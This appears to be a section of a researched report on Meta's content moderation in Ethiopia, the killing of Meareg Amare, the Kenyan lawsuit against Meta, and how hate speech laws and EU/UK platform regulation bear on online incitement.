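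The link between the posts and the killing rests on second-hand accounts. Abrham wasn't there, but says neighbours told him the killers kept mentioning the Facebook post. Meareg's widow, Nigist Hailu, says police told her the attackers had called him "junta", a word that commenters had used under the post. That word was very widely used during the war, so it is weak evidence that the attackers had read the post. The neighbours' account would be much stronger evidence if they repeated it in court.

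### What Meta knew, and its answer

Meta's staff knew that moderation in Ethiopia was weak. In leaked documents from 2021, they rated the country at "dire" risk of violence and scored Meta's capacity to deal with violent content there at zero out of three. Meta's contractor in Nairobi had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people. One moderator told Amnesty International that when they flagged a new term for attacking Tigrayans, Meta could take months to give feedback.

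Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. It applied a United Nations standard under which a company contributes to a harm if it materially increases the risk of that harm, even if its actions alone wouldn't have caused it. This standard is easier to meet than one requiring proof that a particular post caused a particular death. Amnesty didn't assess whether individual posts amounted to incitement under international law.

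The evidence for weak moderation is stronger than the evidence about Facebook's algorithms. Amnesty International argues that the algorithms must have spread the posts because they decide what appears in every user's feed. That shows they were involved, but not that they gave the posts more reach than a chronological feed would have. Internal documents support a more general concern. Since late 2017 Facebook had ranked posts partly by how many comments and other interactions they were likely to attract, and staff warned that this could favour inflammatory material. In one document, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't want to apply certain safety measures broadly if they reduced these interactions much.

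Amnesty International is not neutral, because it has joined the Kenyan lawsuit as an interested party and one of the people suing is on its staff.

Meta's Oversight Board had raised similar concerns in December 2021, when it ruled on an Amharic post claiming that Tigrayan civilians had helped the TPLF kill and rape people in Raya Kobo, a district in Amhara. Meta's software had flagged the post in July 2021 and moderators had removed it, but Meta put it back after the Board took up the case. The Board ordered Meta to take it down again because unverified rumours like this could lead to violence. Meta therefore had some working detection for Amharic nearly three months before the posts about Meareg.

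The Board recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook to spread hate and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta answered in January 2022 that it would "assess the feasibility" of one. By October 2023 Amnesty International had found no sign that the work had started.

Meta disagreed with Amnesty International's findings. In a September 2023 letter, it described changes it made in 2021, such as simpler reporting tools, more investment in detection and more Ethiopian moderators. It said it could now review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, which leaves about 80 of Ethiopia's languages uncovered. Meta had also assessed the risks to human rights before the June 2021 election, but never published the full assessment.

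### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution, filed a petition against Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. Fisseha, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Kenya, says that Facebook posts falsely called him a TPLF agent and that he can't safely go home.

The petitioners sued in Kenya because moderators in Nairobi reviewed Ethiopian posts. They accuse Meta of violating several rights in the Kenyan constitution. They say that its algorithm recommended incitement to users in Kenya, that its failure to remove such posts led to deaths, and that it discriminated against African users by treating users elsewhere better. They want the court to order Meta to stop recommending harmful content, hire more moderators in Nairobi and pay into a fund for victims. Amnesty International puts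 the fund at $1.6 billion in one place and $2 billion in another.

Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to throw out the petition, arguing mainly that the court lacked jurisdiction (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, 2025). It said that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that its contractor there stopped moderating in March 2023, and that the events took place in Ethiopia. It also argued that the dispute was about a contract, because Facebook users agree to terms of service that send disputes to courts in California.

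Judge L. N. Mugambi rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. The petition concerned decisions that moderators in Kenya may have made, and it was for the High Court to decide whether those decisions violated people's rights. The petitioners also disputed Meta's account of its links to Kenya, and a court can settle disputed facts only at a trial.

Some coverage made the ruling sound like a bigger defeat for Meta than it was. The Standard's *Facebook's Ethiopia Sh250b hate speech case puts Big Tech under test* reported that Meta had "a case to answer", which usually means a court has found some strength in the evidence. The judge had not yet examined the evidence. Kenyan courts throw out a case at this stage only if it is hopeless, and one precedent quoted in the ruling allows a claim to proceed "however implausible".

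The judge referred the case to a bench of at least three judges because it raised unsettled questions. The bench must decide how far platforms are accountable when their use of AI leads to rights violations, and whether their algorithms treat some regions worse by design. It must also decide whether Kenyan courts can act when a decision made in Kenya harms people abroad, or when one made abroad harms people in Kenya.

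The case has moved slowly since. Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. In August, *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (Karmi, 2026) reported that the court had still not heard the case itself. The petitioners then applied to add new evidence, and the court scheduled Meta's objections for 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported what happened at that hearing. Gathimba also writes that the truce in Tigray has collapsed, so the dispute is no longer only about a past war.

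### Does online hate lead to violence?

Online hate probably contributed to violence in Ethiopia, but nobody has measured how much. A United Nations commission of experts concluded in 2023 that hate speech, especially online, had stoked tensions and made people "targets of incitement and calls to violence". It called for further investigation into the full extent of the effect.

In October 2019, before the war, Jawar Mohammed, an Oromo politician with a large following, wrote on Facebook that the government wanted to remove the police protecting his house. Protests spread across the Oromia region, and 86 people died in two days. He then posted a call for calm, and the violence stopped shortly afterwards. The timing is fairly strong evidence that posts can affect violence. But an accurate hate speech classifier would have left his first post up, because it wasn't hate speech.

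Facebook's role in the second event is harder to judge. After gunmen killed the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundesa in June 2020, Facebook users called for revenge, particularly against the Amhara. Mob violence and a police crackdown killed at least 177 people. The murder of such a popular figure might have led to riots without Facebook, and the death toll includes people killed by the police.

The effect of posts during the war itself is even harder to isolate. Befekadu Hailu, who runs an Ethiopian digital rights group, told Amnesty International that online hate campaigns intensified when the fighting did, so some of the hate may have resulted from the violence. The government was also detaining Tigrayans because of their ethnicity, and people heard words such as "junta" in everyday conversation as well as on Facebook.

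Amnesty International's interviews suggest how posts could have made ordinary people more willing to take part in harming Tigrayans. A Tigrayan woman in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, said some colleagues believed whatever they read about Tigrayans on Facebook. The journalist Lucy Kassa thought such posts led people to report their neighbours to the police. These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how common such effects were, because Amnesty chose its interviewees for their experience of the problem.

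### What better detection could have changed

Better detection alone would probably have made little difference in Meareg's case, because his son had found the posts and reported them. Detecting the first post on the day it appeared would have given Facebook five more days to act, but it still had 20 days between the first report and the killing.

A classifier could still have helped by moving the reports up the 25 moderators' queue, but the posts might not have scored highly. They consisted of false accusations, a photo and a location, and few African datasets have labels for this kind of exposure. The comments were easier to recognise as dangerous because people called Meareg a "snake" and urged others to go and get him at his house.

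Abrham believes removing the posts would have saved Meareg, but nobody can know. By 14 October, thousands of people could have seen them, and many in Bahir Dar already knew who Meareg was and where he worked. Taking the posts down that day would have stopped them reaching new people for almost three weeks, which might have lowered the risk but couldn't have removed it.

Automated detection matters more when users don't report harmful posts. Leaked documents show that Ethiopian users were less likely to finish a report than users in any other country Meta considered at risk. The reporting screens were confusing and reporting in local languages was inadequate, while Meta blamed a lack of digital skills. But the United Nations commission heard of other harmful posts that stayed up after several reports, so a better classifier would have sent more posts into a system that was already failing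 to deal with the ones users reported.

Facebook could also have slowed the spread of all posts, which doesn't require software that understands Amharic. In an internal memo, an employee described changes to "the mechanisms of virality" as the most effective option tested against content that could lead to violence in places like Ethiopia. In November 2021, six days after Meareg's death, Meta announced that it had limited some resharing there. But such limits also slow warnings and news. Experts consulted by the Oversight Board said that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas affected by the war, and that people relied on Facebook to find out what was happening.

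### Hate speech laws and censorship

Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria have laws against hate speech, but governments can use such laws, or the powers that come with them, against their critics.

Ethiopia passed its main hate speech law, the Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation, in 2020. It bans speech that deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attacks based on ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability, and gives social media companies 24 hours to remove such content once notified. The law was in force throughout the war, but people had little reason to expect the government to enforce it against its own side, because the prime minister and government-aligned accounts were posting attacks on Tigrayans.

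The law's ban on disinformation is especially risky during a war, when officials can call an unwelcome report false. The government also shut down the internet for three weeks after Hachalu's murder, which cut off journalists and families as well as people calling for revenge. A state of emergency declared in 2023 during fighting in Amhara allowed it to close media outlets on vague grounds.

Kenya's constitution doesn't protect hate speech, incitement to violence or propaganda for war as free expression. The National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 makes ethnic hate speech a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Before the 2022 election, Facebook approved test ads containing hate speech from Global Witness. The commission created by the act then threatened to suspend the platform, which would have cut off millions of users for the company's failure.

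A 2025 amendment to Kenya's cybercrime law allowed a state committee to have websites blocked without a court order. The High Court struck that provision down in July 2026, ruling that it violated the freedoms of expression, the media and religion, Capital FM reported.

Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 allows up to five years in prison for spreading racist or xenophobic material online. Authorities have also used the act's broad cyberstalking section against journalists. In June 2021 the government began a seven-month block of Twitter, soon after the company deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists. A platform that enforces its rules against a powerful politician may therefore be blocked nationwide, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the most influential speakers.

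Crude filters can silence people without government involvement. Blocking every post with the word "junta", for example, would also have removed posts in which Tigrayans described attacks on them. The Raya Kobo case is harder still, because a claim that one group has committed atrocities may be a dangerous rumour or the first report of a real crime, and a text classifier can't distinguish the two.

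### What European laws require

The European Union and the United Kingdom regulate platforms' systems as well as individual posts. The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content, including content that stirs up racial or religious hatred, and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from companies and fine them.

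The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create in the EU at least once a year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also publish reports with the number of moderators and indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language. Access Now (2023), a digital rights organisation, pointed investors to the first of these reports when advising them on Amnesty International's findings about Ethiopia.

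None of the main African languages in these datasets is an official EU language, so Meta has to publish these figures for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda or Swahili. Companies can publish more than the law requires. Twitter, for example, included Arabic in the moderator numbers it published under this act in 2023.
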